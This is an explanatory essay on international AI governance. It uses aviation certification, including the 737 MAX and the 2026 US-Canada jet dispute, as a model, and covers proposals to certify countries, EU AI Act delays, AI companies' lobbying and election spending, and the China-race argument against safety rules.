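The Chicago Convention of 1944 obliges its members to recognize an airworthiness certificate issued by the country where an aircraft is registered, provided that country's requirements meet minimum standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 members, sets those standards. A Brazilian plane can therefore land in Chicago without a new American certificate. But before an American airline can register that plane in the United States, American regulators have to approve its design.

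*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) explains that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well each member oversees its own aviation industry and publishes the results. ICAO cannot impose bans, so national regulators decide what to do about a poor result. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also assesses foreign regulators itself, and can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if that country's oversight falls short of ICAO's standards. The EU publishes a list of banned airlines, which sometimes includes every airline that a particular country supervises.

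The FAA's assessments can make airlines want a better regulator at home. When the FAA downgraded Mexico's safety rating in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing American routes but not add new ones, while their American competitors could still expand. The Mexican airlines could add routes again only if their own government supervised them more closely. Mexico amended its aviation law, and the FAA restored its rating in September 2023. This fits the argument that reciprocity strengthens safety rules well, although the Mexican government had other reasons to improve aviation safety.

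The United States and the EU go further under an agreement in force since 2011. The regulator in the manufacturer's home territory does most of the certification of a new design. The other regulator then reviews selected parts, such as new technology, before issuing its own approval. It accepts many simpler changes without any technical review.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a more efficient Airbus. Its larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on a single sensor, and a false reading could trigger it repeatedly. The US regulator, the FAA, certified the plane in March 2017, and the European regulator, EASA, approved it the same month.

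The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. An international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it properly. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the software. The company had a commercial reason to play down the changes, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training.

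Boeing 737 MAX crashes off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killed 346 people. China grounded the plane on March 11, the EU's regulator (EASA) on March 12, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on March 13. Other regulators had relied on the FAA's judgment when they approved the plane, so its mistake put passengers at risk all over the world. But they had kept the power to ground the plane without waiting for the FAA.

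Foreign regulators did not fully return to relying on the FAA. The agency cleared a modified 737 MAX in November 2020, but EASA did its own review and cleared the plane only in January 2021, and Chinese airlines did not resume commercial flights with it until January 2023. EASA's director told the European Parliament that his agency would examine American designs more independently. Boeing later cited global certification requirements as one reason it delayed its next large jet, the 777X.

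A manufacturer benefits abroad from having a home regulator that foreigners trust. Boeing put the cost of the 737 MAX grounding at about $20 billion, far more than it could have saved by avoiding scrutiny. But it saw the potential savings beforehand and didn't see the cost until after people had died in the crashes.

The American response was mixed. In December 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's control over the Boeing employees who do certification work. Two years later, after lobbying by Boeing, Congress waived a deadline in the same law that would have forced the company to redesign the cockpit alerts on two new versions of the MAX, and required other safety improvements instead. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume some of the final checks on new planes that the agency had taken over in 2019.

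An AI agreement modeled on aviation would need the same power to withdraw approval quickly. It would also have to deal with less obvious failures. Regulators everywhere learned of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes within hours, but if an approved security test missed a weakness that let a thief copy a model's weights, the theft might leave no public evidence.

### The threat to Canadian aircraft in January 2026

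A government can also use certification as leverage in a trade dispute. On January 29, 2026, President Trump accused Canada of wrongly refusing to certify four business jets made by the American company Gulfstream. He said he was "hereby decertifying" the Global Express jets of the Canadian company Bombardier and threatened a 50 percent tariff on Canadian aircraft, according to Fortune's *Trump expands trade war with Canada threatening 50% aircraft tariff* (2026). Bloomberg interpreted the wider threat as covering all new planes made in Canada in *Trump Threatens Canada With More Tariffs Over Jet Snag* (2026).

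Bombardier and Gulfstream are direct competitors. BNN Bloomberg's *Trump amps up trade war with Canada by targeting Bombardier* (2026) notes that Bombardier's Global jets were already certified in both countries, so the certification delay in Canada put only Gulfstream at a disadvantage.

Carrying out the threat to decertify Canadian planes would have hurt Americans too. Khaleej Times' *Trump threatens Canada with aircraft tariffs, decertification over Gulfstream approvals* (2026) notes that American airlines fly Canadian-made planes on many regional routes. Officials soon said they would not ground planes already in service, according to domain-b's *Trump threatens aircraft tariffs and Canadian plane decertification in Gulfstream dispute*. Narcity's *Canada just approved US-made jets under threat of massive new tariffs* reported that experts also doubted a president could decertify planes,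 since this is normally the FAA's job.

Canada nevertheless approved all four jets within a month. Morrison (2026) dates the approval of the older Gulfstream G500 and G600 to February 15, and Medicine Hat News (2026) dates the approval of the newer G700 and G800 to February 23.

The Deep Dive's *Canada Certifies Gulfstream G700 and G800 Jets, Closing Aviation Dispute With Washington* reports that Canada's transport minister denied that political pressure had decided the matter and said that Gulfstream had already applied. The minister's account has some support for the older jets, because Fliegerfaust's *Gulfstream certification* found that Canada's regulator had approved a technical condition for them on December 10, seven weeks before the threat.

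The approval of the newer jets is harder to explain without the threat. The FAA had certified them only conditionally in 2024 because of concerns about ice in the fuel system. Newsday reported that Gulfstream had until the end of 2026 to prove that the system worked, and Canada approved the jets before it had done so. The Canadian regulator may have had good technical reasons, but the timing suggests that the threat at least hurried the decision.

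The dispute made Bombardier's sales in the United States, its biggest market for private jets, depend on whether its own regulator approved a competitor's planes. Its chief executive said on February 12 that he expected the approvals soon, according to Bloomberg's *Bombardier Sees Gulfstream Nod in Canada Soon After Trump Threat* (2026). The article doesn't suggest that he lobbied for them. But an exporter in this position gains if its own government is more lenient toward foreign products, contrary to the strengthening argument.

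### Certifying countries instead of models

Trager and colleagues use aviation, shipping and the rules against money laundering as models for AI. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave each country to regulate its own developers:

1. Member governments agree on minimum standards for regulating AI.
2. The organization audits whether a country has put the standards into law and can enforce them. It certifies the country if so.
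3. Members ban imports of AI from uncertified countries, along with goods whose supply chains include such AI.
4. Members may also refuse to export advanced chips and other AI inputs to uncertified countries.
5. To keep its own certificate, each member may have to write these trade bans into its law.

The last step addresses a common weakness of treaties. Punishing a country that breaks the rules usually takes effort, which each member would rather leave to others. If the ban is already in every member's law, trade stops automatically when a country loses its certificate, and members would have to act together to avoid enforcing the agreement. The ozone treaty's ban on trade with outsiders worked in much the same way.

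Trager and colleagues suggest, as an example of a standard, that countries license developers, large data centers and any model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. National regulators would inspect their own developers, so a frontier company would not have to open its laboratory to officials from a rival country. An international organization could inspect companies on behalf of countries that lack the staff. Trager, Kreps and Harack add in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that the arrangement could begin with a few major players and use their trade policies to attract others.

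*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) briefly discusses import restrictions as one of several ways to persuade countries to join an AI governance body, along with offering members access to advanced AI or computing power. It compares the restrictions to bans on flights from places without ICAO certification. The comparison is loose, because ICAO publishes audits and leaves the bans to national regulators.

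| Arrangement | What the regulator or auditor checks | Who does the checking | Penalty for failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA assessments | A country's oversight of its airlines | The FAA, using ICAO's standards | Its airlines cannot add American routes |
| US-EU aviation agreement | An aircraft design | The manufacturer's home regulator, with a partial review by the other | No sales of the design to buyers who would register it there |
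| Trager and colleagues' proposal | A country's regulation of AI | A new international body | Its developers lose sales in member countries, and it may lose access to chips |
| EU AI Act | A developer and its model | The European Commission | Fines or restrictions on sales in the EU, whatever the law at home |

Trager and colleagues note that the share of countries complying with the main international standards on money laundering rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022. They also note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, even though airlines carried thousands of times as many passengers. Neither figure is strong evidence that similar rules would work for AI. Better engines and navigation also made flying safer, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to measure whether the standards reduce money laundering. They also cite a study of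 international treaties which found that those with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims.

### Why an exporter would want its country to join

Under Trager and colleagues' proposal, a developer could not get certified on its own. Even a careful developer would lose its sales in member countries if its own government did not regulate AI properly, so it would have a reason to ask for regulation at home.

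In the earlier example, which used invented figures, a developer gained up to 13 a year if its government repealed a safety rule that its foreign rivals did not face. Now suppose that repeal would also make the country lose its certificate, and the developer would then lose the profit of 20 a year it earns in other member countries. Repeal would leave the developer at least 7 a year worse off, so it should defend the rule.

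The protection depends on how many large markets stay in the agreement. If a member that accounted for 12 of the 20 left, the developer would have only 8 to lose, and repeal could be worth up to 5 to it. If the developer's government then repealed the rule and left too, developers in the remaining countries would have even less to lose. Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a few key markets could start a cascade that leaves only a weaker agreement, or none.

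Certificates also would not stop the members from loosening the standard together. Every country would stay certified, and every developer would keep its foreign sales and spend less on compliance. In the earlier example, the developer gained at least 3 from a joint repeal, and the trade ban does not change that. Conditional market access can penalize a country for weakening its rules alone, but the erosion argument is mainly about countries weakening them together.

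### Open weights, old tests and trade law

Restricting market access is a weak way to enforce safety rules on open-weight models. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses little if a country bans it from selling there, and people in that country can still download the files. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that one country's restrictions are unlikely to contain models that anyone can copy across borders. An import ban could still stop a bank or hospital from openly using an uncertified model, but it would do little to stop a criminal from using one for a cyberattack.

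AI tests also go out of date much faster than aircraft tests. The FAA certified the 737 MAX as an amendment to a design it first approved in 1967. Ho and colleagues observe that models at the frontier one year are outdated and widely available the next, while international bodies set standards slowly. The threshold of 10²⁴ operations that Trager and colleagues gave as an example is already dated, at a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Certifying a country's regulator avoids some of this problem, because the regulator can update its tests without a new treaty. But other members would have to trust that the new tests were as good as the old ones.

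Trade law limits which conditions a country can impose. World Trade Organization agreements allow measures to protect life and health, but not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. Trager and colleagues expect that AI import bans would probably pass the "necessity test", which weighs how important the aim is, how much the measure helps, how far it restricts trade and whether a milder measure is reasonably available. However, they are assessing their own proposal, and they accept that these agreements' coverage of AI is debatable.

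The closest precedent is probably a 1989 American law that banned shrimp from countries the government had not certified as protecting sea turtles about as well as the United States did. Its sponsors were senators from Louisiana, where shrimpers had protested against having to fit turtle-saving devices to their own nets. Four Asian countries challenged the ban. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the United States had applied the law unfairly, partly by pushing other countries to adopt essentially the same program. In 2001 it accepted a revised version that certified any program of comparable effectiveness. An AI rule would probably be legally safer if members asked for equivalent results rather than a copy of their own law.

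A legal victory might have little effect today. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a country that loses a first ruling can often block it by appealing. A large exporter may also prefer to retaliate outside the courts, as the United States did over Canadian aircraft and the minimum tax. The United States is in an even stronger position in AI. Gomes cites estimates by Epoch AI that it has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance. If the United States stayed outside the agreement, members would have to give up many of the best models to enforce their ban, and it could threaten to withhold chips more effectively than they could.

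### American pressure on Europe's digital rules

The EU already makes safety a condition of sale, and its experience since 2025 partly tests whether such a condition can last under pressure from the United States, the largest exporter. In a February 2025 memorandum, the White House threatened tariffs over foreign digital taxes and regulations that burdened American technology companies. In April the American mission to the EU objected to the draft code of practice for general-purpose AI models, but the Commission published the final code in July.

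The United States and the European Union issued a joint statement on trade on August 21, 2025. In it, they promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" but did not mention the AI Act, and the European Commission said its digital laws were not up for negotiation. Within days, Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. In November his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested the EU could get relief from steel and aluminum tariffs if it changed its digital rules.

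In December 2025 the US Trade Representative named European companies that might face restrictions in response to European regulation, including the French AI developer Mistral. Bombardier was in much the same position a month later. But most of the American complaints about Europe concerned its laws on online platforms and competition, not the AI Act.

On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems as part of a package called the digital omnibus. The amending law entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed some of the Act's duties and added two bans:

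| Duty | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under existing EU safety laws, such as toys | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
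| Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |

The Act's four duties for models with systemic risk therefore stayed in force. Developers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Why the EU postponed its high-risk duties

The case for American influence rests largely on timing. In early July 2025 a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause in the AI Act. Four months later, after the trade deal and a series of American threats, the Commission proposed one. The Financial Times reported that month that the Commission was acting under pressure from the Trump administration and large technology companies.

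But pressure from inside Europe began earlier and was more specific. *AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, points to a report on competitiveness that the Commission's president had ordered. In 2024, before Trump returned to office, that report criticized the Act as too complex and restrictive. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Before the Commission published its proposal, the French and German governments had also supported a delay.

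The European standards bodies had also missed their 2025 deadline for writing the detailed technical standards that the Act relies on. Companies would have had to comply with the high-risk duties without an agreed way to show that they had. Many member states had failed to name the authorities that would enforce the Act.

As with the bank capital rules, the EU's choice of what to relax gives some evidence of its motives. It postponed duties that also burden many European manufacturers and employers, but kept the duties on general-purpose models, which apply mainly to American developers and which the American mission had specifically criticized. Loosening those duties would have been the obvious way to satisfy Washington, so the choice suggests that domestic causes mattered more. However, American software companies also benefited from the delay, and the threats may have made it easier for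 its supporters to win.

American pressure could still affect enforcement without any change to the law. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, so it is too early to know whether it will hesitate to penalize American companies. The EU's postponement of its rule was not a reciprocal exchange, because the United States promised nothing specific in return and no other country had a right to object.

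### Whether one standard will prevail

A large market's rules can spread to other countries without any agreement when companies find it cheaper to meet one strict standard everywhere than to make different versions for different places. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the Brussels effect. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Apple, which switched its iPhones to USB-C charging worldwide after the EU required it, because no other government cared much about keeping the old connector.

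Lancieri and colleagues do not expect this to happen with AI, and do not expect governments to harmonize their rules either. In their model, a government regulates, companies decide whether to comply, leave or move their activities elsewhere, and the government decides whether to extend its rule to conduct abroad. The outcome depends on how much governments disagree and on how much companies lose by adapting a product to each market:

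- If governments disagree but adapting is cheap, several local rules can coexist, as with consumer protection.
- If adapting is expensive and the disagreements are small enough to bridge, governments may harmonize their rules.
- If adapting is expensive and other governments do not insist on their own rule, companies may adopt the strictest one everywhere.
- If governments insist on their own rules whatever the cost, the market fragments.

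Lancieri and colleagues think AI will mostly follow the last path, with occasional bursts of cooperation, because governments regard AI leadership as a national security matter. They note that Apple and Meta withheld new AI models from Europe, citing its unpredictable regulation. A company can therefore adapt to a strict rule by selling less in the country that imposed it, which limits how far the rule spreads.

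The effect of EU rules outside Europe probably differs from one duty to another. A developer that secures its model weights for the European market has in practice secured them everywhere. It also need not repeat safety tests on the underlying model for each country. But it can easily label content only in Europe or release a product there several months late. The EU may therefore have more influence over how developers build and protect frontier models than over what they offer to customers elsewhere.

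Events since 2025 support the prediction of fragmentation better than the details behind it. Lancieri and colleagues thought that the United States and European countries might harmonize some rules, partly to make isolation more damaging for China. Instead, the American government threatened Europe over its digital rules and began a regular AI dialogue with China. They also cited the 2024 veto of California's SB 1047 as a success for technology companies, but three states have since enacted nearly the same law, so states have converged more than this example suggested.

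The prediction is also hard to disprove, since almost any mix of conflict and cooperation would fit it. Its more useful claim is that companies may play governments off against one another until every government has weaker rules. The EU's delay is consistent with that claim, but the survival of its duties for general-purpose models is not.

Even where the Brussels effect works, it gives a rule little protection. Companies that apply a European safety standard worldwide do so because it is convenient. If the EU relaxed its cybersecurity duty for frontier models, a developer could reduce security for customers in every country at once, unless another country's law required the same protections.

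## What AI companies have lobbied for

Companies that sell AI abroad have mostly asked governments for safety rules that are lighter, fewer or more uniform. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia disagree about how strict the rules should be, and some have changed their positions since 2023. But most of their public requests concern the rules they themselves face in the United States and the EU, rather than those their foreign rivals face at home.

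### Six companies on the same laws

OpenAI's early lobbying diverged from its public statements. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license developers of the most capable models. A week later he and two colleagues proposed an international authority that could inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. That same week he said OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, though he soon took this back. TIME reported in June that OpenAI had privately urged EU officials in 2022 not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk.

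OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. OpenAI argued that Congress, not the states, should regulate frontier AI. Anthropic, the company most favorable to regulation, asked legislators to narrow the bill, above all by limiting the state's power to penalize a developer before any harm had occurred. Legislators made many of the changes it requested, and Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

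Anthropic endorsed California's next attempt, SB 53, before it passed in September 2025. In a letter that August, OpenAI asked the governor to have California treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. This one-way recognition would have saved OpenAI duplicate work without binding any foreign rival. Meta called the law a step toward balanced regulation after the governor signed it, but weeks earlier it had set up a political committee to support Californian candidates friendly to the AI industry.

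OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU code in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

The companies split most clearly over the 2025 proposal to pause state AI laws for ten years. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass it, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued against it in the New York Times. In March 2025, OpenAI had proposed that the government grant regulatory relief in exchange for cooperation with federal authorities, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026). TechCentral.ie reports that blocking state AI laws is the industry's top legislative priority and that OpenAI is actively pushing for it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in December 2025 that state-by-state regulation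 would bring the industry to a halt.

| Company | EU code of practice | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Blocking state AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | Opposed | Asked California to accept EU or federal commitments instead | In favor; since June 2026, with federal duties in their place |
| Anthropic | Signed | Sought changes, then gave qualified support | Supported | Opposed the 2025 moratorium |
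| Google | Signed | Opposed | Unclear | In favor |
| Microsoft | Signed | Unclear | Unclear | In favor |
| Meta | Refused | Opposed | Welcomed it after it was signed | In favor |
| Nvidia | Not among the first signatories | Unclear | Unclear | In favor |

All six companies have made one international commitment. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to define levels of risk they would consider intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those levels. Nvidia joined later. The promise is voluntary, each company sets its own levels, and no company's promise depends on what the others do.

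### OpenAI's plan to copy the state laws and then displace them

On June 2, 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law. Congress would adopt the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws and then bar states from regulating the same risks. OpenAI called this "reverse federalism". The plan would require a yearly audit by an independent third party, as Illinois will, and a pre-release evaluation of new models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department.

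Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examined the blueprint clause by clause. Khan found that the evaluation would have little force of its own, because CAISI could not block a release and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The auditors would check whether a developer followed its own safety framework, but not whether its public report was complete. OpenAI also left "severe risk" undefined, although the duties on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term.

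Khan's main worry was that Congress might displace the state laws before a federal replacement was ready. Congress could do so with a single vote, but CAISI would first have to develop ways to measure dangers such as loss of control over a model, for which no accepted tests exist. If, hypothetically, Congress displaced the state laws in 2027 and the tests were ready only in 2029, developers would spend two years without state rules and with little to replace them, even if everyone involved wanted the federal version to work.

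Anthropic published a rival plan eight days later. Khan compares it to the Federal Aviation Administration's testing of aircraft, because the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. The two plans therefore differ on whether a regulator can keep a model off the market, which affects a developer's revenue more than the number of reports it has to file.

Companies can also leave the least popular requests to their trade groups. The Great American AI Act, the draft federal bill of June 2026, would have required outside audits. NetChoice, whose members include Google and Meta, objected to the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and said the audits could put trade secrets at risk (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026). The draft's sponsors later introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would displace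 fewer state laws. Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, attributes this change to criticism of the draft, including a letter from more than 200 state legislators.

On September 9, 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. This was in line with the June blueprint, which had already proposed compulsory evaluations. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Google, Meta and xAI agreed at the White House to regulate themselves through internal controls, board oversight and outside audits, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). President Trump called the accord "morally binding". It was much weaker than mandatory regulation, but signing it doesn't show that OpenAI had dropped its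 request for a law, since a company can want both.

### Asking Washington to loosen European rules

Meta has lobbied the American government against EU rules, whereas under the strengthening argument exporters would ask their own government to seek stricter rules abroad. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the company would seek Trump's help when it felt that EU rules discriminated against it. A week later Mark Zuckerberg lobbied American senators to resist laws such as the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. LobbyControl, a German group that campaigns for limits on lobbying, describes both episodes in *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026).

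Meta had also campaigned in Europe. In September 2024, less than two weeks after an official report on EU competitiveness criticized the AI Act, it coordinated an open letter under the name "EU needs AI". LobbyControl found that at least a third of the supporters worked for Meta, received money from it or had a close partnership with it. After the Commission proposed its digital omnibus, which postponed some of the Act's duties, Meta told the Irish government that the package "falls significantly short" and asked for a pause in applying forthcoming digital laws.

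European companies were pressing in the same direction. The French developer Mistral was among those that had asked for a pause in the AI Act, and TechCentral.ie reports that it later took to Brussels a 22-point plan for speeding up European AI development. Maggi and Ossa's model predicts this co-lobbying for product rules, but the model concerns negotiated agreements, and much of the American pressure came as threats.

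LobbyControl and its ally Corporate Europe Observatory believe the omnibus was largely the result of technology lobbying, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*. They point out that the proposals closely match the industry's requests. The industry also had better access than its critics. Of the 138 participants in five Commission workshops, 114 represented companies and 9 represented civil society groups. But the match doesn't show that lobbying caused the change, and the EU had its own reasons for the delay, such as the late technical standards.

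American pressure may have had a more direct effect on enforcement. LobbyControl writes that in March 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, postponed a €1 billion fine against Google for breaking a competition law, reportedly to avoid American retaliation. If the Commission treated the AI Act the same way, the Act could weaken in practice without any change to its text.

### What the companies spent on lobbying

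Meta spent $26.3 million on lobbying in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). Developers that sell little besides AI spend much less, but their lobbying budgets are growing faster. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) found that Anthropic had spent more by mid-2026 than in all of 2025.

The table combines first-quarter figures from Tech Oversight's *653 million in campaign contributions armies of lobbyists* (2026) with second-quarter figures from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Both organizations are advocacy groups, but they took the numbers from the companies' federal disclosures.

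| Company | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | Half-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | Nearly $6 million | About $13.1 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $4.1 million | $5.3 million | $9.4 million |
| Microsoft | $2.6 million | About $3 million | About $5.6 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $1.97 million | $3.5 million |
| Nvidia | $1.3 million | $1.25 million | About $2.6 million |
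| OpenAI | $1 million | $1.2 million | $2.2 million |

From July to September, Nvidia spent $2.15 million on lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a record for each. Infobae notes that Nvidia's figure is not strictly comparable with the others because the company used a different accounting method.

European figures are less precise because companies declare their own yearly budgets. As of May 2026, LobbyControl lists more than €10 million for Meta and €7 million for Microsoft. AppleInsider's *Apple spent more than ever lobbying politicians in the EU in 2025* cites an October 2025 count of €4.5 million for Google. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025) reports that the digital industry's spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025.

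These sums don't show what the companies asked for. Meta and Alphabet also lobby on child safety, privacy and competition, so only part of their spending concerns AI. According to Exame, a disclosure lists the topics a lobbyist raised, not whether the company supported or opposed a bill. Adding companies' budgets together can therefore combine spending on opposing campaigns. Anthropic and Nvidia both reported lobbying on export controls in the third quarter, but Anthropic wants tighter limits on chip sales to China and Nvidia wants looser ones.

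The topics still show what occupied the companies. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), citing the Financial Times, names rules for releasing new models as a main concern after the government's June order against Anthropic's Fable. UA.News's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026) reports that OpenAI lobbied on cybersecurity assessments of frontier models and on legal protection for competitors that share information. Competition law may now discourage American developers from coordinating on safety, and that protection could reduce their legal risk, depending on how lawmakers wrote it.

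### Political committees in the 2026 elections

Much more money went into elections than into lobbying. Two networks of political committees took opposing sides. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* describes preemption as a key point of contention among such committees.

Leading the Future favored light federal rules in place of state laws. Its largest donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First favored stricter oversight. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave half of the money raised by Public First's main committee. Most of the results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

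| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised before the general election | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| New York primary of Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Meta set up two more committees. One of them pledged "tens of millions" to state candidates, according to *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025). A group affiliated with Leading the Future announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single federal rule that would override state laws.

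Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, lost his primary in June 2026. That same month, OpenAI proposed that Congress adopt the act's main duties nationwide, while its president was a leading donor to the campaign against Bores. Brockman gave the money personally, so the donation didn't formally represent OpenAI's position. Some OpenAI employees protested anyway, and Brockman then withdrew a further gift of $25 million.

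Leading the Future's high success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates held safe seats. Some winners did not adopt its views. It spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then supported state AI regulation. Leading the Future also backed Jay Obernolte, who wrote the federal draft with Lori Trahan, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026). Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law.

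Both networks spent mainly on primaries. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept that found they put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general elections. The industry had become unpopular by then, and two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI would do society more harm than good. Politicians interviewed in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) interpreted the Democrats' victory as a warning against siding with the AI industry. That interpretation may overstate AI's role, because a national swing to the Democrats helped candidates who had said little about AI.

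The results make open repeal of safety rules less likely, but they do less to protect the rules from drift. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate. A company that only wants to block updates to a law can therefore succeed with the support of 41 senators, even if most voters want stricter rules.

### The argument that American rules must be light because China's are

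Leading the Future opposed the RAISE Act partly on the grounds that state laws would "open the door for China to win" the AI race, as Lau and colleagues report. Developers have used similar language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, quotes a March 2025 submission in which OpenAI warned the government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". The full argument needs four premises:

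1. Chinese developers face lighter duties than American ones.
2. Safety duties slow American developers enough to matter in the race.
3. A lead gained by dropping those duties would last.
4. The lead would make Americans safer than the duties would have.

Whether AI developers have lighter duties in China depends on the risk and the market. China requires a security assessment for some public services, and a technical standard published in February 2024 describes how developers should prepare for it. They need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a sample. It must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions sampled from a separate bank on forbidden topics. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were testing models themselves, and one company's employee said that approval had taken months. None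 of the three American state laws requires developers to wait for such approval.

But these checks mostly concern political content, discrimination and similar harms. China's official AI safety framework, updated in September 2025, covers weapons and loss of control, but it is only guidance, so China may require less of developers on those risks than California does. A Chinese developer that sells only abroad also avoids the security assessment. The premise holds better for catastrophic risks and export markets than for services inside China.

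In reply to the argument that safety duties slow AI companies down, Abiri says that clear rules can speed up development, because uncertainty about liability also causes delays. He cites a review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which found that environmental regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness. This evidence is useful but indirect, because spending more on filters doesn't usually make a factory fall behind in a race, whereas a three-month delay could matter a great deal to an AI developer. The current state laws impose mainly fixed costs and require no such delay, so the argument about slowing companies down applies poorly to them. It would apply much better to a long mandatory test before release.

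Abiri notes that the performance gap between leading American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months. If a rival can catch up that quickly, a country gains little by giving up a safety rule to save a few months. The figures come from a report published in 2025, and a small gap on one benchmark can hide a larger one in harder work. But a rival that catches up quickly also leaves a country less time before it loses its lead, which is what supporters of light rules worry about.

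If Abiri is right that leads are brief, reciprocal rules are easier to sustain, because a country gains less by cheating. Some supporters of light rules say that a lead would last, but that is when a safety agreement with China would be hardest to keep.

Abiri disputes the claim that a lead over China makes Americans safer. In the near term, he expects fewer safeguards to leave Americans more exposed to cyberattacks and disinformation. Later, capable models could help small groups make biological weapons, and eventually companies in a race might release systems that nobody can control. Moving faster would not protect Americans from any of these dangers if American models caused them. His reply is weaker when the danger comes from foreign models, since an American testing rule cannot stop an attacker from downloading a Chinese model. A rule that both countries adopted would help with that,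 but people who cite competition with China usually call for lighter American rules rather than stricter Chinese ones.

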